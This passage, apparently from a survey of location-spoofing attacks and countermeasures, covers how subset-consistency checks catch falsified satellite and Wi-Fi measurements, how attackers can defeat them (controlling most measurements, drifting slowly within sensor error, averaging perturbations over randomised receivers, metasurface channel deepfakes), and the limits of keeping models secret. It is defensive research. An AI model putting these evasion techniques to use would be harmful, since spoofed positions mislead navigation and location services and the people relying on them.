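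Combining different kinds of signal forces an attacker to falsify more than one system. Liu and Papadimitratos (2025), in *Coordinated Position Falsification Attacks and Countermeasures for Location-Based Services*, found that phones use this protection poorly. As long as the satellite signals seemed good, the map application showed a position close to the false satellite position, even when Wi-Fi and cellular signals contradicted it.

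One defence extends receiver autonomous integrity monitoring, a method from satellite navigation. It calculates many positions, each from a different subset of the available signals, and looks for disagreements. Suppose a phone has six distance measurements, two of them false, and needs three to fix a position on a flat map. Of the 20 possible subsets, 4 contain only genuine measurements and give matching positions, while the positions from the others tend to scatter. If the attacker controls four measurements and makes them consistent, the 4 subsets that give matching positions contain only false measurements. The defence then needs other evidence, such as readings from the phone's motion sensors.

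Liu and Papadimitratos's method relies on no single source, but it assumes that the attacker cannot remove every genuine signal. In their tests, it improved detection accuracy by up to 62% over earlier methods. One of their attacks falsifies satellite and Wi-Fi positions together, which defeats older defences that compare the two. The attack is therefore adaptive against those defences, but not necessarily against the new one. An attacker who knew the new method might move the false position slowly enough to stay within the motion sensors' margin of error, as earlier attackers have done against receivers that combine satellite signals with motion sensors.

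### Keeping the model secret

Keeping a model secret requires almost nothing of an operator, and the surrogate experiments show that it usually weakens an attack but rarely stops it. *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* describes RAFA, an attack that sends universal perturbations through the radio channel and significantly increased positioning errors in both white-box and black-box tests. Secrecy does not protect against random perturbations or imitated access points, because neither requires a model.

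A secret that changes with every measurement would be harder to learn than a fixed set of parameters. An operator with eight receivers could, for example, choose four at random each time, which gives 70 combinations. The attacker would not know which four were in use, but could look for a perturbation that works on average over all 70 combinations, much as Loki's search averages over slightly different rooms. Popovic and colleagues warn that the apparent robustness of randomised defences often comes from masked gradients, so the operator would have to test this defence against an attacker who averages over the combinations.

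Some attacks do not depend on the details of the victim's model. *Spoofing Wireless Sensing with Metasurface-based Physical Deepfakes* (2026) uses a programmable reflecting panel to imitate changes in the surroundings. The attackers train a network to predict how the panel's settings alter the radio channel, then use gradient descent to choose the settings, without access to the victim's sensor. They demonstrated the attack on ordinary Wi-Fi devices. It targets systems that sense their surroundings, and a fingerprinting network might be harder to deceive because the attacker would have to reproduce the CSI pattern of a particular place. But if the false channel matched that pattern closely enough, even a perfectly robust network with secret parameters would report the wrong location.
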